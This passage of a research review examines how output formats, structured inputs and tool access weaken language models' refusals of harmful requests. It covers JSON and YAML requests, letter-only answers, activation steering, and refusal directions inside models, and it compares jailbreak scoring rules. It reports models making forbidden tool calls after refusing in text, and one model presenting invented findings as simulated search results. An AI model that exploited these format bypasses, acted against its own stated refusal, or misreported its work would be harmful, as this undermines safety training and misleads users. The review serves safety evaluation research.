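These figures combine the effect of the matching style with the general damage from fine-tuning, which can be just as large. When the researchers trained the same Llama model on Dolly, a public dataset of about 15,000 ordinary instructions in mixed styles, the success rate of the original harmful requests rose by 41.6 points. The figures for Shakespearean English are low partly because some of the models already answered many harmful requests in that style, so they had less room to get worse.

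The fine-tuning results show that harmless examples in one style can create a format effect, but they don't show that the effects in released models arose this way. In the controlled test, Shakespearean English was riskier than lists in the released models. If heavy exposure to harmless examples made a style risky, we would expect the reverse, because assistants write lists far more often than Shakespearean English.

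A better explanation may be the balance between harmless examples and refusals in each style. A model's training data includes many harmless lists, but probably also refusals of harmful requests for lists. It includes few requests for Shakespearean English, and perhaps no refusals of them. This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that training on safe answers in prose barely improved models' multiple-choice answers. It also fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that adding 50 refusals in the matching style to 10,000 harmless examples was enough to prevent the rise in lists. Most companies don't publish their safety training data, so outsiders can't count the refusals in each style.

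### JSON, YAML and other structured requests

Most safety training uses ordinary language, so data formats are an obvious place to look for gaps. *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (April 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses less when a harmful request arrives as structured data. The formats included JSON, YAML and TOML, which programmers commonly use for settings files, and S-expressions, a notation built from nested brackets. The structured and prose versions used the same words, so wording can't explain a difference in refusals, though it might for style patterns.

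Refusal was substantially lower in all four formats than in prose. XML, which marks up text with named tags, was an exception. XML is as machine-readable as JSON, so this is hard to reconcile with the idea that any machine-readable format makes a model less likely to refuse. A model may process XML more like normal text because similar tags surround ordinary prose on web pages, but this is speculation, and other differences between the formats could be responsible.

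The study also tested whether the format itself lowered refusal by changing the model's internal activity. The four formats that lowered refusal produced similar patterns of activity. The study subtracted the average activity for prose from the average for these formats to get a direction, then added that direction to the model's activity while it ran, a technique called activation steering. Steering towards the structured formats suppressed refusal, and stronger steering suppressed it more. The direction was largely separate from the refusal direction that other researchers had identified.

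Steering experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation because researchers change the model's internal activity and observe the result. But they don't prove that structured requests lower refusal through the same mechanism, since a strong artificial signal can affect a model in ways that ordinary text would not.

Refusals also fell in Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3 Medium, but whether models complied or became evasive instead depended on the model family. Evasive answers don't count as refusals but may disclose nothing, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in danger.

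The study mainly varied the format of the input. A user can send a request in JSON and get an answer in prose, or ask in prose for an answer in JSON. The results concern how a model reads a harmful request, so they do not show whether asking for a JSON answer would have the same effect. Structured input and requests for structured output often occur together, because developers who want a JSON record usually put a schema in the prompt. An experiment on requested output could therefore measure an input effect by accident. To avoid this, researchers would need to include the same schema in both versions of the prompt and change only the instruction about how to answer.

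### Refusing in text and acting through tools

A tool call is also structured output, but another program may act on it immediately. Unlike a harmful paragraph, a harmful tool call can do damage before anyone reads it, such as by sending money or copying private records.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) made the best-controlled comparison of text and tool calls. They gave eight models the same harmful tasks under several conditions and averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction. In one condition, the model had no tools and answered in prose. In another, it could see the relevant tools, but the prompt told it to reply in prose. In a third, the prompt told it to carry out the task with a tool call.

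| Refusal rate | No tools | Tools visible, told to use prose | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

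Refusal rates fell in every model, by 15.5 to 84.4 points from the first column to the last. The two Llama models had similar refusal rates in ordinary conversation, but one refused six times as often as the other when told to call a tool. Describing the model as an agent and encouraging tool use without supplying any tools made little difference, so the description alone doesn't explain the fall.

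In the middle column, tools were available but the prompt still asked for prose, and refusal was 6 to 39 points lower than without tools. This difference accounts for 23% to 62% of the total fall, depending on the model. Much of the effect therefore comes from having tools available rather than from the format the prompt demands.

The scoring changes between the first two columns, though. A language model judged the replies when there were no tools, but once tools were visible, a program checked whether the model had called a harmful one. The lower rates in the middle column therefore reflect models that called a tool despite an instruction to answer in prose. The program would apparently miss a model that followed the instruction and wrote something harmful, which would make the true fall larger. It could also be stricter than a judge in other cases. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge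 that differences in wording and scoring may explain part of the gap.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared individual requests. They wrote 384 matched sets of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and checked the tool calls against 20 rules, such as one against sending private data to an unapproved recipient. Their main measure is how often a request refused in text still led to an unsafe tool call. The last column below shows how often this happened when the model did not refuse in text, calculated from the rates they report.

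| | Refused in text | Unsafe call after refusing in text | Unsafe call after not refusing in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call when it had refused in text, but often only slightly. Qwen3-14B's refusals in conversation barely predicted whether it would act on the same request. Command R 7B looks safest mainly because it rarely used its tools. It made a call in response to only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

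The wording changed here too, because the tool prompts often named specific tools and the conversational prompts didn't. Gupta and colleagues say they can't attribute the gap to the tools alone. Their measure also doesn't include a second attempt in text, which would show how many refusals would have changed anyway. Jordan's repeated prompts suggest that some would, but probably far fewer than half.

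A model can refuse a request in its text and still make the forbidden tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 on tasks with access to sensitive records. Even with a system prompt that stressed privacy and authorisation, they found 219 such cases in about 4,500 runs. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

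Some of these may be late refusals rather than contradictions. The researchers scored the text that came after the last tool call, so a model might have opened a record, found that it was private and then declined to share it. That would still be a problem, because the model had already accessed the data, but it is different from refusing while continuing to help.

Most of the difference between models came from how often they used tools at all. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call was between 11% and 24% for all six models. Claude's behaviour was safer in outcome, but this measure can't distinguish between recognising the danger and a general reluctance to use tools.

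Counting only tool calls can also make a model look safer than it is. Nawal and colleagues found that Mistral-7B called the web tool for 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models they tested. But 64.5% of its responses without a call were harmful, because it could answer from its own knowledge. Its overall rate of harmful responses was 67%. Across all seven models, about a third of the tool calls made in response to harmful requests came with a written refusal. A complete test therefore has to score both the text and the calls.

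### When an output format prevents tool calls

Tool access can lower refusal, but an enforced output format can stop a model from using its tools. Li, Zhang and Lv reported this in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (June 2026), after a business system they ran stopped looking things up. They gave seven models tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. With tools and no schema, every model called a tool every time. When the answer also had to follow a JSON schema, the six open-weight models never called one, while GPT-5.4-mini still did every time.

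The cause was constrained decoding. In the Qwen models, a tool call begins with a special tag, but a JSON record has to begin with a brace. The software blocked every token that didn't fit the record, including the tag, so the models could not start a tool call. Telling them they had to use a tool made no difference, and neither did additional training, because the block applies after the model scores the possible next tokens. The researchers ran only five rounds per model in each condition, but the mechanism explains why the result was all or nothing.

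Some of the models then filled in the record anyway. One labelled its invented findings as simulated search results, and others returned empty lists or a note that a search was needed. When the researchers let the models use their tools first and enforced the schema only for the final answer, the tool-call rate returned to 100%.

The study used harmless tasks, so it doesn't measure refusal, but it does reveal a problem for studies that do. If a researcher tested whether models make harmful tool calls while also enforcing a schema on the final answer, some models would make no harmful calls and appear safe only because the software had made the calls impossible. The same masking can block a written refusal, and in both cases the result doesn't show what the model would otherwise have done. Running some harmless tasks under the same settings would catch the problem, because if a model never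 calls a tool on those tasks either, it isn't refusing.

### Do machine-like formats lower reluctance?

Survey respondents admit more to a laptop than to an interviewer, which suggested that models might refuse less when their answer is an impersonal data record. Models do refuse less in several machine-like settings, but none of the experiments isolates the effect of the answer's impersonal form. The study of structured requests changed the model's input, and the tool experiments changed what the model could do. In the tool experiments, much of the drop in refusals occurred while the prompt still asked for prose.

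Other results count against the hypothesis that an impersonal form makes models less reluctant. If it did, code should have had a larger effect than verse, but in Xiao and colleagues' controlled test, a request for a code function raised the attack success rate by 3.5 points, while a poem raised it by 10.2 and Shakespearean English by 28.7. XML is as impersonal as JSON, but it didn't lower refusal. In the PhantomFill experiment, GPT-5.5 declined every time in JSON when the fields allowed it, though that test concerned missing knowledge, not harm.

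Unfamiliarity explains these results better than impersonality. Safety training probably includes few refusals in Shakespearean English, few in response to a settings file and, for many models, few in which the model withholds a tool call. The fine-tuning experiments give this explanation some causal support, since they show that the mix of examples in a style can change refusal in that style. But while the training data remain secret, the explanation can fit almost any result, because a researcher who finds low refusal in some format can always suppose that the format was rare in safety training. Researchers could test the idea properly on models with public training data, such as OLMo, by first counting the refusals in each format in that data and then predicting where refusal will be weakest.

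Testing the impersonality hypothesis requires a different experiment. Researchers would send the same harmful request in prose, with no tools available, and ask for the answer either as a short letter with five labelled parts or as a JSON record with the same five fields. In both versions, they would tell the model that it may decline any part. Before scoring, a program would convert all the answers to one layout so that the judge couldn't tell which format the model had used.

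## What a format instruction changes inside the model

Refusal counts show that a format affects whether a model refuses, but not how. A format instruction might keep the model from detecting that a question is dangerous. Or the model might detect the danger and answer anyway, because the format leaves it no way to begin a refusal. Both failures would produce the same refusal rate, so telling them apart requires measuring what happens inside the model between the question and the first word of the reply.

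### Candidate explanations and their predictions

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two general reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for avoiding harm, and some requests force a choice between the two. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which general training prepares a model for a huge range of requests but safety training covers far fewer. The paper gives requests for unusual output formats, such as JSON, as an example of this mismatch.

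If the objectives compete, the model should refuse less often as the format instruction becomes more forceful, even in a common format. If safety training doesn't cover the format, the risk should lie in rare formats, and adding refusals in those formats to the training data should fix the problem. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would solve neither problem and might worsen the second, because they can follow more kinds of request than their safety training covers. Their evidence was indirect because they couldn't inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude.

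A model's safety may also depend on the first few words of its reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. That rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, when the researchers started its replies with the first words of a refusal. Within harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

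Ordinary training could easily produce this pattern. People who write example answers rarely start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. If this explanation is right, a format should suppress refusal whenever it rules out the usual opening words, which a single letter and a JSON record do but a list doesn't. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training, including deep into the reply, so newer models may depend less on their opening words.

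The remaining explanation treats recognising harm and refusing as separate processes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this at two points in the prompt in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the user's request, models' internal activity grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful one. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that open the model's turn, it grouped them by whether the model would refuse.

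Zhao and colleagues also changed the model's activity directly while asking it whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activity towards the harmful group made the model answer "yes". Pushing it towards refusal generally left the answer at "no", although the same push made the model refuse ordinary requests. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues said that the refusal signal may be shallow and mainly produce the words models use to refuse.

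Models also seem to keep recognizing harm after they start replying. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm inside models grew stronger as a harmful reply got longer, though they were clear only at the markers that normally open a model's turn. A format could therefore leave recognition intact and weaken only the link between recognizing harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method meant to strengthen that link. This explanation is compatible with any of the others, which address why the failure happens rather than where.

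### The refusal direction and the tuned lens

Llama-3.1-8B passes each token through 32 layers. After each layer, the model's working state for that token is a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Researchers treat each activation as a point in space, so the difference between two activations is a direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

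*r* = (1/|*H*|) Σ *h*(*x*) − (1/|*S*|) Σ *h*(*y*)

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and token, the first sum covers every harmful instruction *x* in the set *H*, and the second covers every harmless instruction *y* in the set *S*. The team calculated *r* at many layers and positions and kept the version that best controlled refusal. In 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding *r* made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse fewer harmful ones. With *r* added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous".

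Researchers use cosine similarity to measure how closely a prompt's activation *h* aligns with the refusal direction *r*: cos(*h*, *r*) = *h*·*r* / (|*h*||*r*|). It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed, although steering along any of them had a similar effect on how much a model refused. A low reading on one direction therefore doesn't rule out refusal activity along others.

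The tuned lens is a way to read a model's likely next word at each layer. Normally a model converts only its final activation into word probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same conversion to earlier layers, but those layers encode information differently and the results can be misleading. In two models, for more than half the layers, the logit lens often predicted the word that the model had just read. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a learned correction for each layer *l*:

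*p*ₗ = softmax(*W* · norm(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ))

The matrix *A*ₗ and the list of numbers *b*ₗ translate the activation into the form that the last layer uses. The model's final step then rescales it (norm), gives every word a score (*W*) and turns the scores into probabilities (softmax). Training adjusts *A*ₗ and *b*ₗ until *p*ₗ matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The lens therefore estimates what the model is about to write from one layer's activation.

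### From a hazardous question to a letter

Epifantsev and colleagues used both tools to study why models refuse less when they must answer with a letter. They first put their 3,668 hazardous-knowledge questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in open form, asking each question eight or ten times. Llama refused in 10% of these runs and Qwen in 1.3%. When the questions were multiple-choice, Llama picked the right letter about as often on those it had mostly refused as on those it had never refused, so ignorance evidently doesn't explain its refusals.

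The researchers tracked refusal through the layers by measuring the probability that Llama's next word would be "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other answers. For Qwen, they also included "As", the start of "As a language model".

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers at which the answer letter emerges (multiple choice) | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Layers over which the refusal word builds up (open form) | 11–25 | 16–35 |
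| Layer at which the refusal direction is strongest | 11 | 16 |

In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped within a few layers, and the pattern was the same whether or not the model refused the open-ended version. The probability of the refusal word stayed near zero throughout. In the open-ended version, the refusal word's probability rose gradually, and it rose further for the questions the model refused most often.

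Similarity to the refusal direction showed a similar pattern in Llama. At layer 11, questions that were mostly refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple choice. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03, so the open questions were 0.08 to 0.09 above that baseline and the multiple-choice versions less than 0.01 above it. Almost all of the signal was therefore lost, which is a larger drop than the threefold reduction Epifantsev and colleagues describe. Even in open form, the questions scored only about a quarter of the way from the harmless prompts to a set of plainly harmful ones, which scored 0.34.

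To look for a cause, the researchers scored each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another, by how much it raised the probability of the four answer letters. They then disabled the ten highest-scoring heads, most of them in the last quarter of the network. The probability of the right letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers changed little.

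The last test varied only the instruction, using 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple choice. Telling the model to answer with only a letter cut the refusal word's probability from about 0.5 to 0.05. The effect was much the same for three wordings of the instruction, and whether it appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Sentences that only introduced the task left most of the probability in place, even one that told the model to choose the correct option, so refusal was suppressed by the demand for a single letter rather than the request to choose.

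### Does the letter outrun the refusal?

The format instruction probably weakens the refusal signal directly, so the letter then faces little competition. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude instead that the model commits to a letter quickly and that this fast process suppresses the slower build-up of refusal. But the refusal signal is already missing at layer 11, and the letter doesn't emerge until layer 15. Activity in one layer can depend only on the layers before it, so the letter's emergence can't have caused the refusal signal to be missing at layer 11.

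The disabled heads come later still, and disabling them raised the refusal probability only to 0.05, a level the instruction test treats as suppressed. Some of that rise may occur simply because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one. The chosen heads raise the probabilities of all four letters, so disabling them makes every other word more likely, including "I", which may already have been one of the most likely. The experiment shows that these heads help keep the refusal word out of the reply, but it is weak evidence that they stop a refusal from forming.

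Refusal didn't recover in Qwen3-8B, or in Llama when the system prompt strictly required a letter answer. The paper describes such a prompt as its standard multiple-choice set-up, so it isn't clear which prompt produced the recovery.

The tuned-lens comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers trained separate lenses on open questions and multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice prompts almost always ended in a letter, and that alone may be why their lens shows a near-zero chance of refusal at every layer. The timing of the right letter is more trustworthy, because a general preference for letters wouldn't favor the right one.

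The refusal-direction result is clear only in Llama. In Qwen3-8B, similarities were near zero in both formats, and the comparison used only 40 refused questions that the model answered correctly and 27 that it got wrong. Both models are small, and all the questions come from one benchmark. The researchers calculated the refusal direction from a different set of harmful prompts, so it may fit these technical questions poorly.

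The instruction test is the strongest part of the study. It changed one feature of the prompt and measured the model's actual next-word prediction, and the effect was large under every wording. The test doesn't depend on the lens, the refusal direction or the choice of heads.

### How the explanations fare

An unfamiliar layout can't explain the result in Llama, because the model still gave the refusal word a probability of about 0.5 when the options were printed but it wasn't told to answer with a letter. Its safety training therefore extends to multiple-choice questions, but it may have included few refusals in reply to a letter-only instruction. Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments indirectly support this narrower explanation, since harmless examples in one style weakened refusal most in that style.

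The instruction to answer with only a letter also makes following instructions conflict with refusing, as the competing-objectives explanation requires. Chen and colleagues describe their results in the same terms. But the result doesn't show that stronger wording matters, because the letter-only instruction also differs from the others in what it forbids.

The idea that safety rests on the first few words of a reply makes the most specific prediction, and Llama's behavior fits it. Nearly all of Llama's refusals start with "I", and refusals drop sharply when the instruction rules that word out. But the instruction also affects the model before the reply begins. Epifantsev and colleagues measured Llama's similarity to the refusal direction at the marker that closes the user's message, and it was already low there.

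A format instruction therefore seems to work differently from constrained decoding, which on its own would block the refusal text without weakening the refusal signal inside the model. A schema in the prompt could weaken that signal before the software blocks any text. Formats may also affect refusal through more than one internal mechanism, since the steering experiment on structured requests suppressed refusal along a largely separate direction.

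No one has tested whether a model still recognises a question as dangerous when it has to answer with a single letter. Epifantsev and colleagues calculated their direction from prompts that models refused and prompts they didn't. The two groups probably differ in harmfulness as well as in refusal, so a low reading could mean that either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal is weak.

Moving the format instruction to after the question would help to show whether it stops the model from registering harm or takes effect later. In the templates that Epifantsev and colleagues print, the instruction comes before the question. These models read from left to right, so their activity at the last word of a question can't depend on anything that follows. The harm signal that Zhao and colleagues found at that point would therefore be identical with and without the moved instruction. If refusals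 still collapsed, the model would have registered the danger in both cases, and the cause would have to come later.

### The instruction and the options

The instruction test is compatible with Chen and colleagues' ablation on GPT-4o, even though removing the harmful options caused most of the drop in harmful answers in that ablation. Each experiment held fixed what the other varied. Epifantsev and colleagues included the options in every version of the instruction test, so it can't measure the options' effect. Chen and colleagues removed the options but still told the model to answer and explain.

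Where the two studies' experiments overlap, both show that printed options do little by themselves. GPT-4o rarely gave harmful answers when the options appeared with no instruction, and Llama was still likely to start a refusal under similar conditions.

The two teams also measured different things. Epifantsev and colleagues tracked whether a reply would begin with a refusal, while Chen and colleagues counted harmful answers. A model with no options to endorse might write something vague or harmless, which would lower the rate of harmful answers without raising refusal. The options differed too, since Chen and colleagues' were all harmful, while each question in the hazardous-knowledge benchmark has one correct answer and three wrong ones.

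Research on harmless questions suggests how the options and the instruction could work together. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to predict a model's choice from its internal activity, using school science questions and a task about colours. Right after the last option, the classifiers could predict which option the model would pick. The letter it would write became predictable only later, near the point where the answer begins. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, the early signal still tracked the content of the chosen option, while the late signal tracked its new letter.

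The options may therefore give the model something to select, while the instruction makes a letter the only acceptable way to begin. Without the instruction, a model could prefer an option and still start its reply with "I". So the jump at layers 15 to 18 might reflect the choice of a letter rather than the choice of an answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) had already traced the choice of a letter to between one and three middle layers at the end of the prompt, with a few later heads raising the letter's probability. Epifantsev and colleagues found much the same pattern, but they too looked near the end of the prompt, when the model may already have picked its answer and be attaching a letter to it.

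Wong and colleagues didn't use questions that models refuse. A model about to refuse may never select an option, in which case the format instruction would have to start the selection as well as shape the reply.

### Declining from ignorance and declining to prevent harm

PhantomFill tested required fields only on questions that models couldn't answer. Whether the same pressure would weaken safety refusals depends partly on how much those refusals share, inside a model, with refusals to answer such questions. Son and colleagues found a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 between the directions for the two kinds of refusal, which suggests a large overlap, but *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found a much smaller one.

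Itai and colleagues studied three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and harm. For each reason, they built pairs of prompts that differed only in the part that should make a model decline. One pair, for instance, asked who wrote a real novel and who wrote an invented one. They calculated a direction for each reason from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B. The directions for missing knowledge and harm had a similarity of 0.19. That is far below 0.70 but well above chance, since random directions in this model had similarities within about 0.02 of zero.

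Differences in method probably account for much of this gap. Son and colleagues matched the topic and wording of their two kinds of question, so both directions may include similar changes of content. They also kept only the question sets that all six models refused and answered as intended, and reported the overlap at the layer where it was greatest. Itai and colleagues took their questions about missing knowledge from general trivia and their harmful requests from a safety test set, and did not select either by how the model behaved. Their figure of 0.19 also compares directions from two slightly different layers, those where steering worked best. The first team's choices tend to raise the similarity and the second team's tend to lower it, so the true overlap may lie between the two figures.

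Son and colleagues also report a figure that makes the overlap look larger than it is. They took a common direction midway between the two directions and found that each had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along it. This follows from the similarity *c*, because the component is √((1 + *c*)/2). Two unrelated directions would score 0.71, and Itai and colleagues' pair would score 0.77.

Steering gives better evidence that the two kinds of refusal are connected. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who played a nonexistent character in a film. The model replied that it didn't recall anyone of that name, but after the researchers weakened the harm direction, it named a made-up actress. Weakening the direction for ambiguous questions also made the model less likely to decline when it lacked knowledge, but had little effect on refusals of harmful requests. A change that makes a model less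 cautious about one kind of question therefore won't necessarily affect the others.

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and works out its reasons in later layers. If so, a format instruction that weakens the early commitment should suppress both kinds of refusal. The layer depths in the findings are consistent with this. The overlap peaked between a quarter and halfway up the network, and Epifantsev and colleagues found the refusal signal missing at layer 11 of 32, about a third of the way up. But the studies used different models and prompts, and neither study of the two kinds of refusal varied the output format.

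At most, it follows that required fields could plausibly weaken safety refusals too. Outside researchers can't check this in GPT-5.5, the model that showed the effect of required fields most clearly, because they don't have access to its activations.

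## How scoring rules and answer quality affect the results

A fall in refusals does not show what the model gave instead. It may have selected content that the asker supplied, such as one of four harmful options, or stated new and correct harmful detail. It may also have invented an answer, as GPT-5.5 did in PhantomFill when it had to fill in a required field about replies it had never seen.

An answer that gives new and correct detail is the most dangerous kind, because it gives the asker something they didn't have. An answer that only selects from the asker's own ideas gives them at most a recommendation, and an invented answer may not work. If the model should have refused, all three are failures of its safety training, so researchers have to decide whether to measure the failure or the harm.

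*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) categorizes useless answers to jailbreaks, which are requests altered to get past a model's refusals. Some answers are unrelated to the request, some contain only superficial fragments, and some give relevant instructions that are wrong or impractical.

### One set of answers, four rates

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 harmful questions in prose, then asks them again through a form that lists possible methods and requires a choice and a comment. The model responds as follows.

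| Response | Prose | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and gives nothing | 78 | 20 |
| Apologises, then gives new and correct detail | 2 | 5 |
| Selects a listed method and adds nothing new | 0 | 40 |
| Adds detail that is wrong | 4 | 25 |
| Gives new and correct detail without apologising | 16 | 10 |

The size of the format effect, and even its direction, depends on what counts as a harmful response.

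| A response counts if it... | Prose | Form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains no refusal phrase | 20% | 75% | +55 points |
| endorses or supplies harmful content | 22% | 80% | +58 points |
| adds harmful-looking detail to the request | 22% | 40% | +18 points |
| adds correct harmful detail to the request | 18% | 15% | −3 points |

The second rule suits testing whether safety training held, and the last suits testing danger. Chen and colleagues' strict measure falls between the second and third rules, because it accepts a logical reason for choosing a supplied option.

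Real differences between scoring rules can be larger than these. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored responses from three small models in three ways. One jailbreak translated 50 harmful requests into less widely used languages, which gave 150 cases across the models. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 of them as successes, a trained classifier counted 94, and a language model with a detailed rubric counted 4. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

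Readers can't correct for this by assuming that one method is always stricter. When the requests were embedded in a science-fiction story, the classifier counted none of the 150 cases as successes and the rubric judge counted 56. A judge's score may therefore depend on an answer's style as well as its content, and this is a serious problem for studies that compare prose with verse or news stories.

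The rubric comes from an earlier test called StrongREJECT, and its formula shows what it leaves out:

*z* = (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

Here *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted a response as a success if *z* was above 0.5. The formula has no term for correctness, so a detailed and convincing falsehood can score the maximum of 1. A bare letter would probably get the lowest rating for specificity, so even with the highest rating for convincingness it would score only (1 + 5 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. A model that answered only with letters could therefore choose a harmful option every time and have none of its responses counted as successes.

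### Whether judges notice false answers

Judges often rate false answers as harmful. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 responses from models that had chosen to give a deliberately wrong answer rather than refuse in a multiple-choice set-up. A plain language-model judge rated 57.8% of the responses as successful jailbreaks, and a judge using the StrongREJECT rubric rated 95.5% as successful.

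The researchers built a stricter method, SEAV, which splits an answer into steps, checks each step by web search and then checks the order of the steps. It still passed 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers. Nobody checked each answer independently, so some of those may have been right by accident.

On three of four public test sets, SEAV rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled responses that earlier scoring had labelled successes. The true share of useless answers could be higher, because SEAV accepts many false ones, or lower if it also rejects some correct ones. Either way, a large share of the answers counted as successful attacks may not work.

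A rubric judge can pass a list of steps even when their order makes the procedure unworkable. Wu and colleagues took 137 harmless how-to guides and reordered the steps so that they no longer worked. The rubric judge changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had originally passed, while SEAV changed its verdict on 61.0%. A request for numbered steps could therefore raise a measured success rate by making answers look more like working procedures, even if the content is no better.

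### Accuracy after a refusal fails

Checking whether a dangerous answer is correct takes expertise, and the check itself can produce dangerous information. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then applied eight existing jailbreaks. They measured separately how often a model answered and how often its answers were correct.

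The jailbreak tax is the proportion of accuracy lost when a jailbreak is used. It is calculated as (*B* − *J*) / *B*, where *B* is the accuracy of the original model and *J* is the accuracy of the answers a jailbreak obtains. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. The highest tax in mathematics was 92%, but some methods barely reduced accuracy, and a method's success at getting answers didn't predict the accuracy of those answers. Countering the instruction to refuse was enough to restore full accuracy. The models had therefore kept their knowledge, and the losses came from the way some jailbreaks altered the request.

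More recent evidence suggests that strong models lose much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice science tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Across the models, accuracy fell less on hazardous biology questions, which need mostly recall, than on graduate-level science questions (12.0% against 21.8%). These figures use the best of ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and test, so a typical attempt would do worse.

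Multiple-choice scores also understate any loss, because random guessing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If accuracy falls from 80% to 25%, the model does no better than guessing, but the formula gives a tax of 69% rather than 100%.

Neither study compared output formats. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more text to a request tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. An instruction to answer in JSON or with a letter adds very little text, so if it bypasses a refusal, the answer may be close to the model's best.

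### Whether formats lower answer quality

Output format can affect answer quality on harmless tasks too. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues found that strict formats could hurt performance on reasoning tasks but help with classification. They suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some classification mistakes.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) looked for the source of the loss. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. On the tasks with right answers, they compared free-form answers, answers to a prompt requesting the format, and answers to that prompt with constrained decoding.

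Most of the accuracy loss came from the prompt. In the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it before any enforcement. Enforcement raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% without improving accuracy, so broken formatting doesn't explain the loss.

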